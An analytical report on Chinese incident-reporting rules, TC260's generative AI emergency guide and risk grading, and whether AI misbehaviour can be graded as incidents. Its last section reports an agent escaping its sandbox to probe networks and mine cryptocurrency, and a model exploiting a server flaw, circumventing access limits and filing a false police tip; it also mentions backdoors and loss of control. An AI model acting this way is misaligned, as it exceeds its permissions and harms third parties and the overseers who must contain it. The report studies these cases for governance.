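According to PwC, the reporting period starts when the operator becomes aware of the incident. A company that discovers an intruder after six months isn't already late, though it may have to explain why it took so long to notice. The Measures also require operators to make their security and maintenance contractors promptly tell the operator about any incidents they find. If a crime may have occurred, the operator must also tell the police.

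If the cause or likely course of the incident is still unclear at the deadline, the operator can first report just the basic facts: the operator's identity, the affected systems, the incident's time, place, type and grade, the harm so far, and the measures taken. A ransomware victim must also include the ransom demand. The operator then adds the likely further harm, a preliminary analysis of the cause, and clues about the attacker.

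Sources differ on how soon the operator must supplement its first report. China Law Library's translation gives 24 hours. Mayer Brown, PwC and Zhong Lun use "promptly" or similar wording, with no fixed time. Yang found that the official online form gives 72 hours from the first report. Filing the supplement within 24 hours would satisfy all of these versions. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the operator must also send a full review covering the causes, the response, the harm, who was responsible and what it has learned.

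The form requires the operator to enter an initial type and an initial grade. This is one place where an incident's type matters under the Measures, because the operator has to enter something even if no type fits. Yang also found that the form offers only the top three grades, which is consistent with Zhong Lun's view that general incidents need no report. But Yang notes that the Measures don't explicitly exempt general incidents, and suggests that cautious companies may wish to report them anyway. Mayer Brown points out that industry rules may also require a report when the CAC's thresholds don't.

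### Penalties for not reporting

The Reporting Measures set no fines of their own and rely on the penalties in other laws. The size of a fine therefore depends heavily on which law applies.

Before its 2025 amendment, the Cybersecurity Law set fairly small fines for operators that neglected their security duties, which included reporting incidents. Under penalty guidelines from Beijing's police, *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*, such an operator got a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refused, or if its neglect led to harm such as a data leak, it faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the managers directly responsible faced fines of 5,000 to 50,000 yuan. The amended law, in force since January 2026, increases the penalties, according to PwC.

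The Personal Information Protection Law allows far larger penalties. Yang and Zhong Lun note that for grave violations, the authorities can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's revenue, and may suspend its business or revoke its licence. They can also fine the people responsible and temporarily bar them from senior posts.

The grade doesn't set the size of the fine. The Chengdu chatbot company would risk the larger penalties if it hid its leak, because the leak involved personal information. A company that hid a seven-hour outage of critical infrastructure might not risk them if no personal information was lost, even though its incident was particularly major and the chatbot company's was only major.

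Regulators may choose to treat an operator leniently if it took precautions and reported the incident promptly. According to Zhong Lun, the operator must also have followed its emergency plan and effectively reduced the harm. A company that reported within the hour but had no emergency plan might not qualify.

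## How has TC260 already applied the scheme to generative AI services?

In September 2025 TC260 published the Generative AI Response Guide (生成式人工智能服务安全应急响应指南), a voluntary manual that helps companies running chatbots, image generators and similar services respond to security incidents. It keeps the categories and four grades of GB/T 20986-2023 and adds AI examples, such as large-scale misinformation and tampering with a model. It mainly covers harmful content, data leaks and attacks on AI services. It doesn't address loss of human control over AI, and it doesn't appear to have a grade for a dangerous capability that testers find before release.

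### Who the Guide is for

TC260's secretariat issued the Guide on 15 September 2025, according to China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025), and released it a week later. Zhang and colleagues describe it as China's first attempt at a structured emergency playbook for generative AI.

The Guide belongs to a series of practice guides that TC260 describes, in the foreword to a January 2026 draft from the same series, as technical documents that spread knowledge of cybersecurity standards and help people apply them. The Guide is voluntary, but TC260 prepared it to help carry out the CAC's binding 2023 interim measures on generative AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

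An emergency plan based on the Guide, TC260's own manual, would probably also help a provider qualify for lenient treatment under the Reporting Measures.

The Guide applies to providers of generative AI services and to the government departments that handle their incidents, according to the law firm Lifang & Partners' *Weekly News* (2025). A laboratory that trains models but offers no service is therefore outside the Guide's stated scope. A developer that only publishes a model's weights is probably outside it too. If another company builds a public chatbot on those weights, that company is the provider.

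This matches the general approach of Chinese AI regulation. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, Chinese legal scholars and industry figures wrote in the journal *Science* that the country's rules focus on service providers, with exemptions for research and for open-sourcing models. They consider this good for innovation, but suggest more caution with frontier models because people could misuse open-source models in extreme ways.

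### Ten categories, with AI examples for three

The Guide sorts incidents by the method in clause 5.1 of GB/T 20986-2023, which is based on causes, threats, attack methods, harms and other factors, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025). The Beijing draft's sample plan for a city bureau lists the same four factors, which probably also come from the revised national standard.

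Summaries of the Guide differ on how many categories it has. AI Safety in China describes three: content security, data security and cyberattacks. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten, as do Zhang and colleagues, who trace them to GB/T 20986-2023. LexisNexis' summary names the same three types but adds "among others", which helps explain the difference.

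The ten categories are almost certainly the parent standard's, from malicious programs to "other", though none of these summaries lists them all. If so, TC260 adapted the existing categories to AI by adding examples, without creating a new category. The examples in the published summaries fall into three categories.

| Category | Examples for generative AI | What changes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information content | Illegal or harmful output, including explanations of how to hack a system or steal data | The service itself writes the content |
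| Data security | Leaks, tampering, data poisoning | Corrupted data can change how a model behaves |
| Network attack | Tampering with a model, denial of service | An attacker can alter the model and leave the service running |

The information-content category changes the most. In an ordinary content incident, somebody posts a rumour on a forum or defaces a news site, but a generative AI service may write the rumour itself, in slightly different words for each user, without an attacker.

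According to AI Safety in China, the Guide takes its definition of illegal and harmful information from existing national AI standards. The most likely source is GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues write that it lists 31 risks, including discrimination, unfair commercial conduct, violations of individual rights and unreliable service. A recruitment chatbot that marks down women's applications could therefore cause a content incident without saying anything politically sensitive.

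The hacking example is unusual because it treats help with a crime as an incident. Under the Guide's approach, a chatbot's explanation of how to break into a hospital's network can be a content incident even if the user never tries it. AI Safety in China found no similar references to other dangerous kinds of misuse, so it is unclear whether instructions for making a nerve agent would also count. They could well be "harmful and illegal information", but the Guide's summarised examples don't include them.

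These content incidents fit awkwardly with the definition in clause 3.4 of the parent standard, which requires harm to networks, information systems, data or business applications. The Guide may still cover them, because in Lifang & Partners' summary an incident can affect the AI service's "business applications and data". A chatbot that gives dangerous advice is arguably a damaged business application, even if its servers are working perfectly.

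That argument would bring many more AI failures into the scheme. But a voluntary guide can't change the identical definition in the Reporting Measures. A provider could agree that its chatbot's false answers were a content incident under the Guide and still deny that it had a legal duty to report them.

### How the Guide grades an incident

Lifang & Partners list three grading factors:

- how important the affected AI applications and data are
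- how severe the business losses are
- how severe the harm to society is

These are close to the three factors in the Beijing draft, but TC260's wording gives data a place beside the applications and refers to business losses instead of system losses. (It may have taken this wording from the 2023 standard, in which case the change has nothing to do with AI.)

If a greeting-card generator and a city's medical advice chatbot both go offline for an hour, the chatbot's outage should get the higher grade under the importance factor. Injuries and deaths would presumably count as harm to society, since neither of the other factors covers them.

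Lifang & Partners explain that an incident's overall grade combines its levels on the three factors, but they don't explain how. The method could make a large difference. For example, a health chatbot with 20,000 users might tell diabetics to stop taking insulin, putting several in hospital. The service is small and keeps running, so its importance and business losses are low, but the harm to society may be high. The incident would be serious if the highest factor sets the grade, but might be only general if the factors offset each other. The CAC's binding Grading Guide lets a single condition determine the grade, and a provider would be wise to use the same approach.

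The four grades run from level 1, particularly major, to level 4, general. AI Safety in China gives an example for each of the top two:

- Particularly major: large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.
- Major: a mass leak of sensitive personal data.

Neither example includes a number, so a provider still needs the CAC's thresholds to grade a leak. If 120 million people's conversations leak, the Guide's example suggests that the incident is major, but the Grading Guide sets the threshold for a particularly major leak at 100 million people. The provider would have to report the higher grade because the Grading Guide is binding.

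TC260's misinformation example covers cases that the CAC's thresholds leave out. The CAC counts views and reposts of harmful content only when someone has attacked and tampered with a website or platform. Suppose that, after a faulty update, a popular chatbot tells millions of people that banks will freeze their accounts the next morning, and crowds gather outside branches. TC260's example suggests that this could be a particularly major incident if it threatened national security. Under the CAC's binding rule, officials could give it that grade only through a general clause, because nobody attacked the chatbot.

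The grade also determines how a provider reports an incident. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, reporting is immediate for level 3 (relatively major) and above, and routine for lower levels. The duty to report under the Reporting Measures also begins at relatively major incidents, but the Guide covers general incidents too. If providers did report small failures routinely, officials could see patterns, such as the same fault in several companies' chatbots.

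### What a provider should do

The Guide divides emergency response into four phases: preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and review and improvement. Zhang and colleagues note that China's Emergency Response Law also has four phases. The law's last phase is recovery and reconstruction, which suits physical disasters such as earthquakes better than chatbot incidents. The Guide includes restoring the service in the response phase and uses the last phase for learning from the incident.

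One of the draft's example incidents shows how the phases might work. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes an AI system that generated misleading medical information, and the response was to stop the information from spreading and correct it. A health chatbot that recommended adult doses of a painkiller for toddlers would be one such case.

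In the preparation phase, the company sets up an incident response team, writes plans for different categories and grades of incident, trains its staff and runs drills. On the technical side, it builds a knowledge base of security risks, keeps keyword libraries for spotting harmful content, regularly updates a library of tests, protects its data and strengthens its defences against attack. LexisNexis adds that the management side of this phase follows clause 5.2 of GB/T 20985.1-2017, a general standard on managing security incidents that predates today's chatbots by several years.

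In the monitoring phase, the company watches the model's inputs, outputs and parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and the system's traffic in real time, with automatic alerts. The error in the toddler example is hard to detect this way. A keyword filter can catch a banned slogan, but "give two tablets every six hours" contains no suspicious words and would be good advice for an adult. The company is more likely to discover the fault from a parent's complaint or from a test that asks about children's doses.

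Once the company learns of an incident, the team assesses and grades it, activates the relevant plan, investigates the cause and contains the harm. It also reports to the regulator if the grade requires it. AI Safety in China mentions suspending the service and retraining the model as ways to contain an incident. Suspension is quick but cuts off users who were getting good advice. Retraining is slower, and the company would need to check that it had fixed the problem, so the Guide's advice to test the service before resuming it is especially important for AI.

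Afterwards the company audits what happened, shares what it learned and updates its plans. In this case, it might add children's doses to its test library and include the incident in its next drill.

Most of this is ordinary incident management. The AI-specific parts are mainly the monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs, the test and keyword libraries, and retraining.

### What changed after the draft

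TC260 published a draft of the Guide on 18 December 2024 and took comments until 31 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. The two-week comment period was short for a new scheme, although the final version took almost nine more months.

The main structure stayed the same from the draft to the final version. The draft already had the three grading factors, four grades and four phases, and according to MLex's *China's TC260 issues draft guidelines for generative AI security-emergency response* (2024), it had ten types of incident. The known differences are in the examples, and they are hard to interpret because the summaries of the two versions include different ones.

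Werner's account of the draft includes cases of discriminatory output and false information, as well as the misleading medical advice. It suggests that a "Grade 1" incident could involve manipulated AI models, or harmful content that disrupts public safety. The harmful content example is similar to the final version's example of a particularly major incident, misinformation that threatens national security. The mention of manipulated models shows that the drafters didn't reserve the top grade for harmful content.

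Zhang and colleagues report that in April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. AI Safety in China describes the Guide as part of the effort to build these systems. TC260 had published the draft four months before the speech, so the speech didn't start the work, though it may have given it more weight.

### Is it mainly a content-control document?

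Judging by the headline of *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), the consultancy Trivium China sees the Guide as a content control standard. The article acknowledges, however, that the Guide covers a range of risks, including misinformation and cyberattacks.

Good evidence supports the headline. The example of a particularly major incident is about misinformation, the draft's example cases were about AI output, and keyword libraries are a traditional tool of Chinese content control. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) argues that China's generative AI standards as a group reflect the leadership's concern that AI tools will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Zhang and colleagues also cite an Asia Society analysis that ranks information control as the government's main concern in regulating AI.

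However, much of the Guide serves purposes other than controlling content. It covers monitoring network traffic and preparing for denial-of-service attacks, which a company doesn't need to do to stop a chatbot from discussing forbidden subjects. Its example of a major incident is a leak of personal data. Zhang and colleagues also list model tampering and backdoors among the incidents it covers. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase in a prompt, that makes the model behave differently. An attacker could use one to make a coding assistant write insecure software.

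"Content" here covers more than politically sensitive material. It includes false medical advice and discriminatory answers, which would also worry a regulator with no interest in political censorship. The Guide therefore seems better described as a security manual that gives content an unusually large role. Zhang and colleagues similarly find that China's AI safety rules in general aim mainly at content and security harms, not at preventing catastrophes.

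### What the Guide leaves out

AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the Guide, and none to loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. TC260 was aware of that risk, since in the same month it added preventing loss of control to the principles of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Another gap is that the Guide encourages providers to test their models but doesn't clearly treat a dangerous capability found in testing as an incident. If a laboratory learns a week before release that its model can help a novice make a nerve agent, it has nothing to measure under the three grading factors, because there is no running service to assess for importance, no business loss and, so far, no harm to society. The Guide doesn't apply at all to a laboratory that offers no service.

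The case is less clear when the model is already public. The Guide treats an explanation of hacking techniques as a content incident, so a provider might grade a dangerous answer that a user received. It is harder to identify an incident if only the provider's testers saw the answer, even though the model and the danger are the same.

AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, also fit the scheme poorly. An agent that deletes a company's records has damaged data, so the event meets part of the parent standard's definition. But the published examples cover model outputs, data leaks and attacks on services, not agents that exceed their authority.

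OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that in February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that misleading instructions, configuration flaws or a malicious takeover could cause OpenClaw to perform unauthorised operations. In March CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, warned that the agent might misinterpret a user's instructions and delete emails or core production data. Regulators also restricted OpenClaw's use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

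Zhang and colleagues don't mention an incident grade for any of these steps. This is weak evidence against the Guide, because the alerts were about what OpenClaw might do, and officials don't need to grade an incident to issue a warning. It does show that officials could respond to a risky agent without the grades. The Guide would also be hard to apply to OpenClaw, since organisations can run open-source software themselves, with no central provider monitoring every input and output.

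The Guide's procedures may be easier to extend to agents than its grades are. After the OpenClaw alerts, the state-backed AI Industry Alliance advised organisations to monitor for abnormal behaviour in real time and to shut down, trace and fix any risk as soon as they found it. Those steps closely resemble the Guide's monitoring and response phases. AI Safety in China similarly suggests that the Guide's response teams and reporting channels could eventually help with more advanced risks. A company that has practised suspending a chatbot will probably stop an agent faster, provided that someone notices what the agent is doing.

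## Which AI risks do TC260's other documents name, and are they tied to incident grades?

TC260's other documents name several AI risks that the Generative AI Response Guide leaves out, including loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The documents do little to connect these risks to incident grades. TC260 also grades AI systems on a five-level risk scale, and four of the levels share their Chinese names with the incident grades, but the scale rates what might go wrong with a system rather than incidents that have happened.

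### The first framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024, divides risks into two groups. Inherent risks, such as poisoned training data, stolen model parameters and hidden backdoors, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from how people use AI, and range from automated phishing to "information cocoons", in which people see only what already interests them.

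Some of these risks have little to do with incidents. For example, TC260 includes foreign export restrictions under supply-chain security. If the US government bans the sale of a chip, a Chinese laboratory may suffer badly, but nobody has damaged its networks or data. In GB/T 20986-2023, by contrast, a supply-chain attack is an intrusion through a supplier's product.

The 2024 version already covered both catastrophic risks that attracted attention a year later. It warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise people need to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also said that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. However, it put this risk last in a list of ethical risks, after changes to the traditional social order.

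TC260's remedies included keeping sensitive weapons data out of training and giving AI systems in key sectors effective emergency controls. TC260 also began its risk grading by calling for AI systems to be graded by their features, functions and uses, and tested according to their risk levels.

### What version 2.0 added

TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, the same date as the one on the Generative AI Response Guide. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the new version added a third group of risks, called derivative risks, for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. These include job losses and pressure on energy supplies.

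The new version describes in more detail how AI could help someone build a weapon. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), TC260 warned that broad training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training takes in dual-use knowledge. The main remedy they describe is still the one from 2024, excluding sensitive data from training. It wouldn't stop systems that look up documents while answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, from retrieving the same information later.

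On loss of control, TC260 now says it can't rule out sudden leaps in AI's intelligence that lead to systems "vying with humanity for control", in the translation Jiang quotes. Sheehan and Singer note that an appendix requires people to make the final decision at critical stages, and that TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

These remedies don't require a precise definition of loss of control, but an incident category would need one. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes two senses. In the first, a system stops working according to rules or people's wishes, and in the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A bank's AI agent that deletes the wrong files but stops when told to is out of control only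 in the first sense. If officials counted incidents of both kinds, they would record many ordinary malfunctions as loss of control.

Sheehan and Singer also highlight new warnings about open-source models. A flaw in a popular base model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain such models for their own purposes. An incident report from one operator may show only a small part of such a problem.

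Version 3.0 followed in September 2026, after TC260 had already drafted its guidelines on AI applications and its standard for grading their risks.

### How TC260 grades risk

Under version 2.0, a system's risk level depends on how intelligent it is, where people use it and on what scale. A simple spam filter in one office would rank low on all three, while an autonomous agent that manages a national power grid would rank high.

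SESEC translates the five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious, which hides an overlap with the incident grades. TC260's later draft guidelines give the Chinese names of the levels as 低, 一般, 较大, 重大 and 特别重大. The last four are also the Chinese names of the incident grades (general, relatively major, major and particularly major). A Chinese official who hears a chatbot described as "重大" therefore can't tell from the word alone whether it refers to the chatbot's risk level or to an incident the chatbot caused.

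The method was tentative at first. The CAC's release statement, in Geopolitechs' translation, describes version 2.0 as "exploring risk grading methods". According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard ten days after the release. It published the draft on 15 July 2026 (Mok, 2026, *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*).

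Under the draft standard, according to China Briefing, a developer or operator first classifies an application by its setting, its capabilities and its task, such as content generation, decision support or autonomous control. The company then assesses how likely and how severe each risk is, and assigns the application one of the five levels. The highest result applies, much as a single threshold can set the grade of a cybersecurity incident.

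Scale is no longer a main heading, though an application with more users would presumably have more severe effects if it failed. An appendix lists risks in five areas: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. These cover much more than damage to networks, systems and data.

The standard isn't final. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments, and China Briefing takes the 14-month window as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of industry input. The year may be a mistake, because 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication, and TC260 allowed 60 days for another batch of draft standards that August.

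### A risk level is not an incident grade

| | Risk level | Incident grade |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An AI system or application | An event |
| Timing | Before use, and again after major changes | After the operator learns of the event |
| Scale | Five levels | Four grades |
| Basis | Likelihood and severity of possible harm | Mainly the harm done and the importance of the affected system |
| Main effect | Helps decide which precautions to take | Helps decide whom to tell and how soon |

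A high-risk system can have a trivial incident. If an AI system that controls a chemical plant's valves loses its connection for ten seconds overnight and a backup takes over, the incident is probably general at most. A greeting-card generator may be low-risk, but leaking the personal information of 12 million users would be a major incident under the CAC's Grading Guide.

Before deployment, a company might reasonably give a system a lower risk level because a certain failure is very unlikely. Once that failure has happened, the fact that it was unlikely is no reason to lower the incident's grade.

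An AI risk level alone can't make something an incident, but TC260 could still use risk levels to help grade incidents, as the Beijing draft's sample plan uses protection levels. A ten-minute failure of a medical system would then rank above a ten-minute failure of a card generator.

### The 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025

The national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, contains a more specific list of risks. An appendix to the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) groups them as follows:

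- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, pornography and harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy
- two failures that matter mainly in sensitive services such as medicine and finance: grossly inaccurate answers and unhelpful ones

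None of the 31 items mentions weapons or loss of control. Instructions for making a nerve agent could fall under the catch-all item for other content the law prohibits, or under the item on danger to people's health.

The standard measures how often these risks appear, while an incident grade depends on what happened in a particular case. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. A medical chatbot might pass with 97%, yet one of its few bad answers could lead to a patient's death. Another might fail with 85% because of mildly sexist jokes, without causing anything that officials would call a serious incident.

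Providers have some duties that resemble incident response. They must monitor inputs for attacks, accept complaints, regularly check models for backdoors and set up emergency measures for them. When they find a safety problem, they must deal with it promptly and improve the model, for example by fine-tuning it. But the standard's requirements for training data, models and safety measures don't include a duty to report an incident to a regulator or to grade it. That duty comes from the Reporting Measures, which took effect the same day as the standard.

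### The draft guidelines on AI applications

The closest link between risk levels and incident grades is in the draft guidelines on AI application safety that TC260 published in January 2026. They cover AI systems in every industry, from a system's planning to its retirement. Their drafters included two large state banks, Huawei, Alibaba and the health ministry's statistics centre. Like the Generative AI Response Guide, they belong to TC260's series of voluntary practice guides.

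Before building an application, an organisation should:

1. identify its risks, using version 2.0 of the Framework
2. give it one of the five risk levels
3. assess the AI safety maturity of every company that will build or run it
4. choose safety measures, and write plans for monitoring and emergencies

In step three, each company's maturity level must be at least as high as the application's risk level. Suppose a bank wants AI to approve loans and rates the project's risk at the fourth level, major. If its software contractor has reached only the third maturity level, the contractor must improve or the bank must replace it.

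Step four of the draft refers organisations to the Generative AI Response Guide, which has the four incident grades, for help with emergency plans. The draft doesn't list GB/T 20986-2023 itself among its references. The Response Guide fits only part of the draft's scope, because TC260 wrote it for services that generate text, images and other content, while the draft also covers AI that controls machines. For example, a factory preparing for a robot arm that strikes a worker would find advice about keyword libraries and harmful content.

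The draft twice uses the phrase "重大安全事件" ("major safety incidents"). It says operators should be able to shut down an application or switch to a backup when such an incident occurs, and should keep records that help investigators decide who was responsible. The glossary doesn't define the phrase. TC260 probably just means serious incidents, because reading it as the second-highest incident grade would oddly leave out the highest grade, particularly major incidents.

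One provision of the draft addresses injuries to people, which the CAC's numerical thresholds omit. It encourages operators whose AI could cause such injuries to arrange in advance for immediate, unconditional relief to victims of major accidents, on the grounds that responsibility for AI failures is hard to establish. A victim could therefore get help before officials had decided whether the accident counted as a cybersecurity incident.

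Incidents can also affect risk levels. After a "major risk event", or a significant change in an application's setting, intelligence or scale, the operator should test whether the application's safety design still works. If it doesn't, the project goes back to the planning stage, where the organisation sets the risk level. An accident could therefore lead the organisation to raise an application's risk level, even though that level played no part in grading the accident.

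### Agents and other work in 2026

The project most likely to become binding concerns AI agents. In July 2026 Xinhua carried a report that the Standardization Administration had approved work on a mandatory national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求), covering agents that companies offer to the public. The CAC oversees the project. China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, leads the drafting with an electronics standards institute and CNCERT.

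According to the report, risk has spread from what AI says to what it does. The report names four problems: information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intent. The last category covers behavioural failures whether or not an attacker is involved. The report doesn't mention incident grades, and describes the standard's purpose as setting safety requirements that testers can check. CNCERT's involvement may make it easier to link the standard to incident grades later, since CNCERT handles incidents as well as writing standards.

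TC260 has also addressed agents in voluntary guidance. USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines Addressing AI Browser Security* (2026) lists a July draft on how agents interact with other services and tools, and another on AI browsers. In May, TC260 issued ethics and safety guidelines for AI applications, which the World Internet Conference (2026) describes as a principle-based reference document.

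USITO's *TC260's Seven National Standards for Public Comments* (2026) includes an August 2026 draft of the fourth part of a standard on managing cybersecurity incidents. This part covers coordination, and its title doesn't mention AI. The same batch includes a method for assessing AI safety maturity, which could supply the maturity levels that the January guidelines need.

In January 2025, TC260 drafted an "AI Safety Standards System" that set out which standards it would need to carry out the first Framework. Sheehan and Singer report that some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within nine months. The system is a plan for writing standards, so a company can't use it to grade an incident.

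Nor does the amended Cybersecurity Law fill the gap, since its new article on AI doesn't mention incidents or create grades for them.

### Which incident categories could record these risks?

The table matches risks from TC260's documents and the planned agent standard with the closest categories in GB/T 20986-2023. Derivative risks are the hardest to match. Rising unemployment, for example, has no single operator to report it and no clear moment at which a four-hour deadline could start.

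Even a good match only identifies the type of event, which must still meet the definition of an incident in clause 3.4.

| Risk | Where it appears | Closest incident category | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Framework 1.0 and 2.0 | Data security | Good, with its own subcategory |
| Stolen model parameters, leaked user data | Framework 1.0 | Data security | Good |
| Backdoors in models | Framework 1.0, GB/T 45654-2025 | Security hazard, or network attack once someone exploits them | Partial, since an unused backdoor may have done no harm |
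| Injection and adversarial attacks | GB/T 45654-2025 | Network attack | Probably good |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Framework 1.0 | Network attack or malicious program | Good, but the category doesn't record AI's role |
| False or discriminatory output | Framework 1.0, GB/T 45654-2025 | Information content | Partial, since the output may not damage a system or data |
| Agents that exceed permissions or misuse tools | Planned agent standard | Improper operation | Uncertain, since the subcategories seem meant for people |
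| Agents that depart from the user's intent | Planned agent standard | Improper operation or equipment and facility fault | Uncertain |
| Help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Framework 1.0 and 2.0 | Information content | Poor |
| Loss of human control | Framework 1.0 and 2.0 | Other | Poor |
| Job losses, pressure on energy supplies | Framework 2.0 | None | None, since these are long-term trends |

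## Can an AI system's own misbehaviour be graded?

China's standards only partly cover an AI system's own misbehaviour. Officials could usually find a category for a system that misbehaves without an attacker, but the category would describe the event badly. They could also grade the event, but usually only as "general", the lowest grade, because an AI system can exceed its limits without causing an outage, a leak or a large loss. This would be the likely result in two documented cases: a Chinese AI agent mined cryptocurrency during its own training, and an American model sent the police a false tip about a murder.

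### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from an Alibaba-linked team, describes the training of ROME, an agent that plans tasks and writes and runs code. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. The team intended ROME to stay inside a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems.

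Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to probe the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as a conventional security incident, such as a misconfigured network control or a break-in, but the violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time. The engineers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

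In the most striking instance, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have given outsiders a way past the controls on incoming traffic. It also diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. No prompt had asked for either action, and the tasks didn't require them. Matching timestamps alone could be a coincidence, but the model's logs also showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic, so an intruder is an unlikely explanation.

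### Classifying and grading the ROME case

If the team had to handle this episode under the current Reporting Measures, it would first have to decide whether the episode met the definition of an incident in clause 3.4. The cause would qualify, and harm to an information system is plausible, since the agent took computing power and weakened the network's defences. An effect on the country, society or the economy is harder to find. The developers mention higher costs and legal and reputational risks, but these fell on one company, so a strict reader could conclude that no incident had occurred.

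If the episode does count, several of the standard's ten categories come close.

| Category | What fits | What it wrongly assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour | The firewall detected unusual traffic | The traffic is the problem, not a symptom of it |
| Improper operation | Someone or something used resources without authorisation | A person broke a rule or made a mistake |
| Equipment and facility fault | Software did something its makers didn't intend | A component broke, or has a defect that engineers can locate and repair |
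| Malicious program | The servers mined cryptocurrency | Somebody planted harmful software |
| Security hazard | The sandbox let traffic out | The flaw lies in the configuration, and fixing it solves the problem |

The team could sensibly record the incident as "abnormal behaviour" on the first morning and change that to "improper operation" after the investigation. "Unauthorised use of resources" accurately describes what the agent did. But a manager who sees "improper operation" on a form will probably look for the employee responsible, and no employee had done anything wrong, except perhaps in setting up the sandbox. To fix the problem, the team built new training data, including examples of an agent completing risky tasks safely.

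An equipment fault is a worse match. The servers and the firewall were working, and the model was running code as its developers wanted it to. Engineers can't replace the faulty part of a model as they would a faulty disk, though someone could still call the model's behaviour a design defect.

A company's training cluster is unlikely to be critical information infrastructure, and the developers describe no outage or leak of personal information. The remaining criterion is direct economic loss, which must reach 5 million yuan for the incident to be graded as relatively major. If an hour on one processor costs 20 yuan, the agent would have to divert a thousand processors for more than ten days to cause that much loss.

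The incident would therefore be graded general at most, and the team wouldn't have to report it. Officials could try to raise the grade because the outside connection might have let an intruder in, but they would then be grading harm that hadn't happened.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported a more varied set of events in October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, some on websites run by US government agencies. The Chinese categories fit some of these actions better than others.

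| What Claude did | Closest Chinese category | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Network attack | Nobody had set out to attack the server |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Improper operation | The category seems meant for staff, not for a model filling in a public form |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee | Data security or improper operation | No person decided to take the data, which may be intact |
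| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own browsing tool | Improper operation | It is hard to find harm to anyone's system |

The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about a killing listed there. The tip went to the site's spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

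Suppose a Chinese laboratory's model had sent the same tip to a Chinese police site. The tip would have added a false record to the site's data, so an official could make a weak case for harm under clause 3.4. But no detective read the tip, so a wider effect on society would be hard to show. The abnormal-behaviour category wouldn't fit, because the site received a form through the usual channel. The "false information" subcategory matches what the tip said, but it mainly concerns published content, and the tip was a private message. Improper operation is again the least bad choice.

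No system stopped, no records leaked and there was no obvious financial loss, so the event could only be graded "general". That seems right for this event alone. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September.

Even if the tip had convinced the police and they had arrested an innocent man, the event would have met none of China's numerical thresholds, because none of them covers injuries or wrongful arrests.

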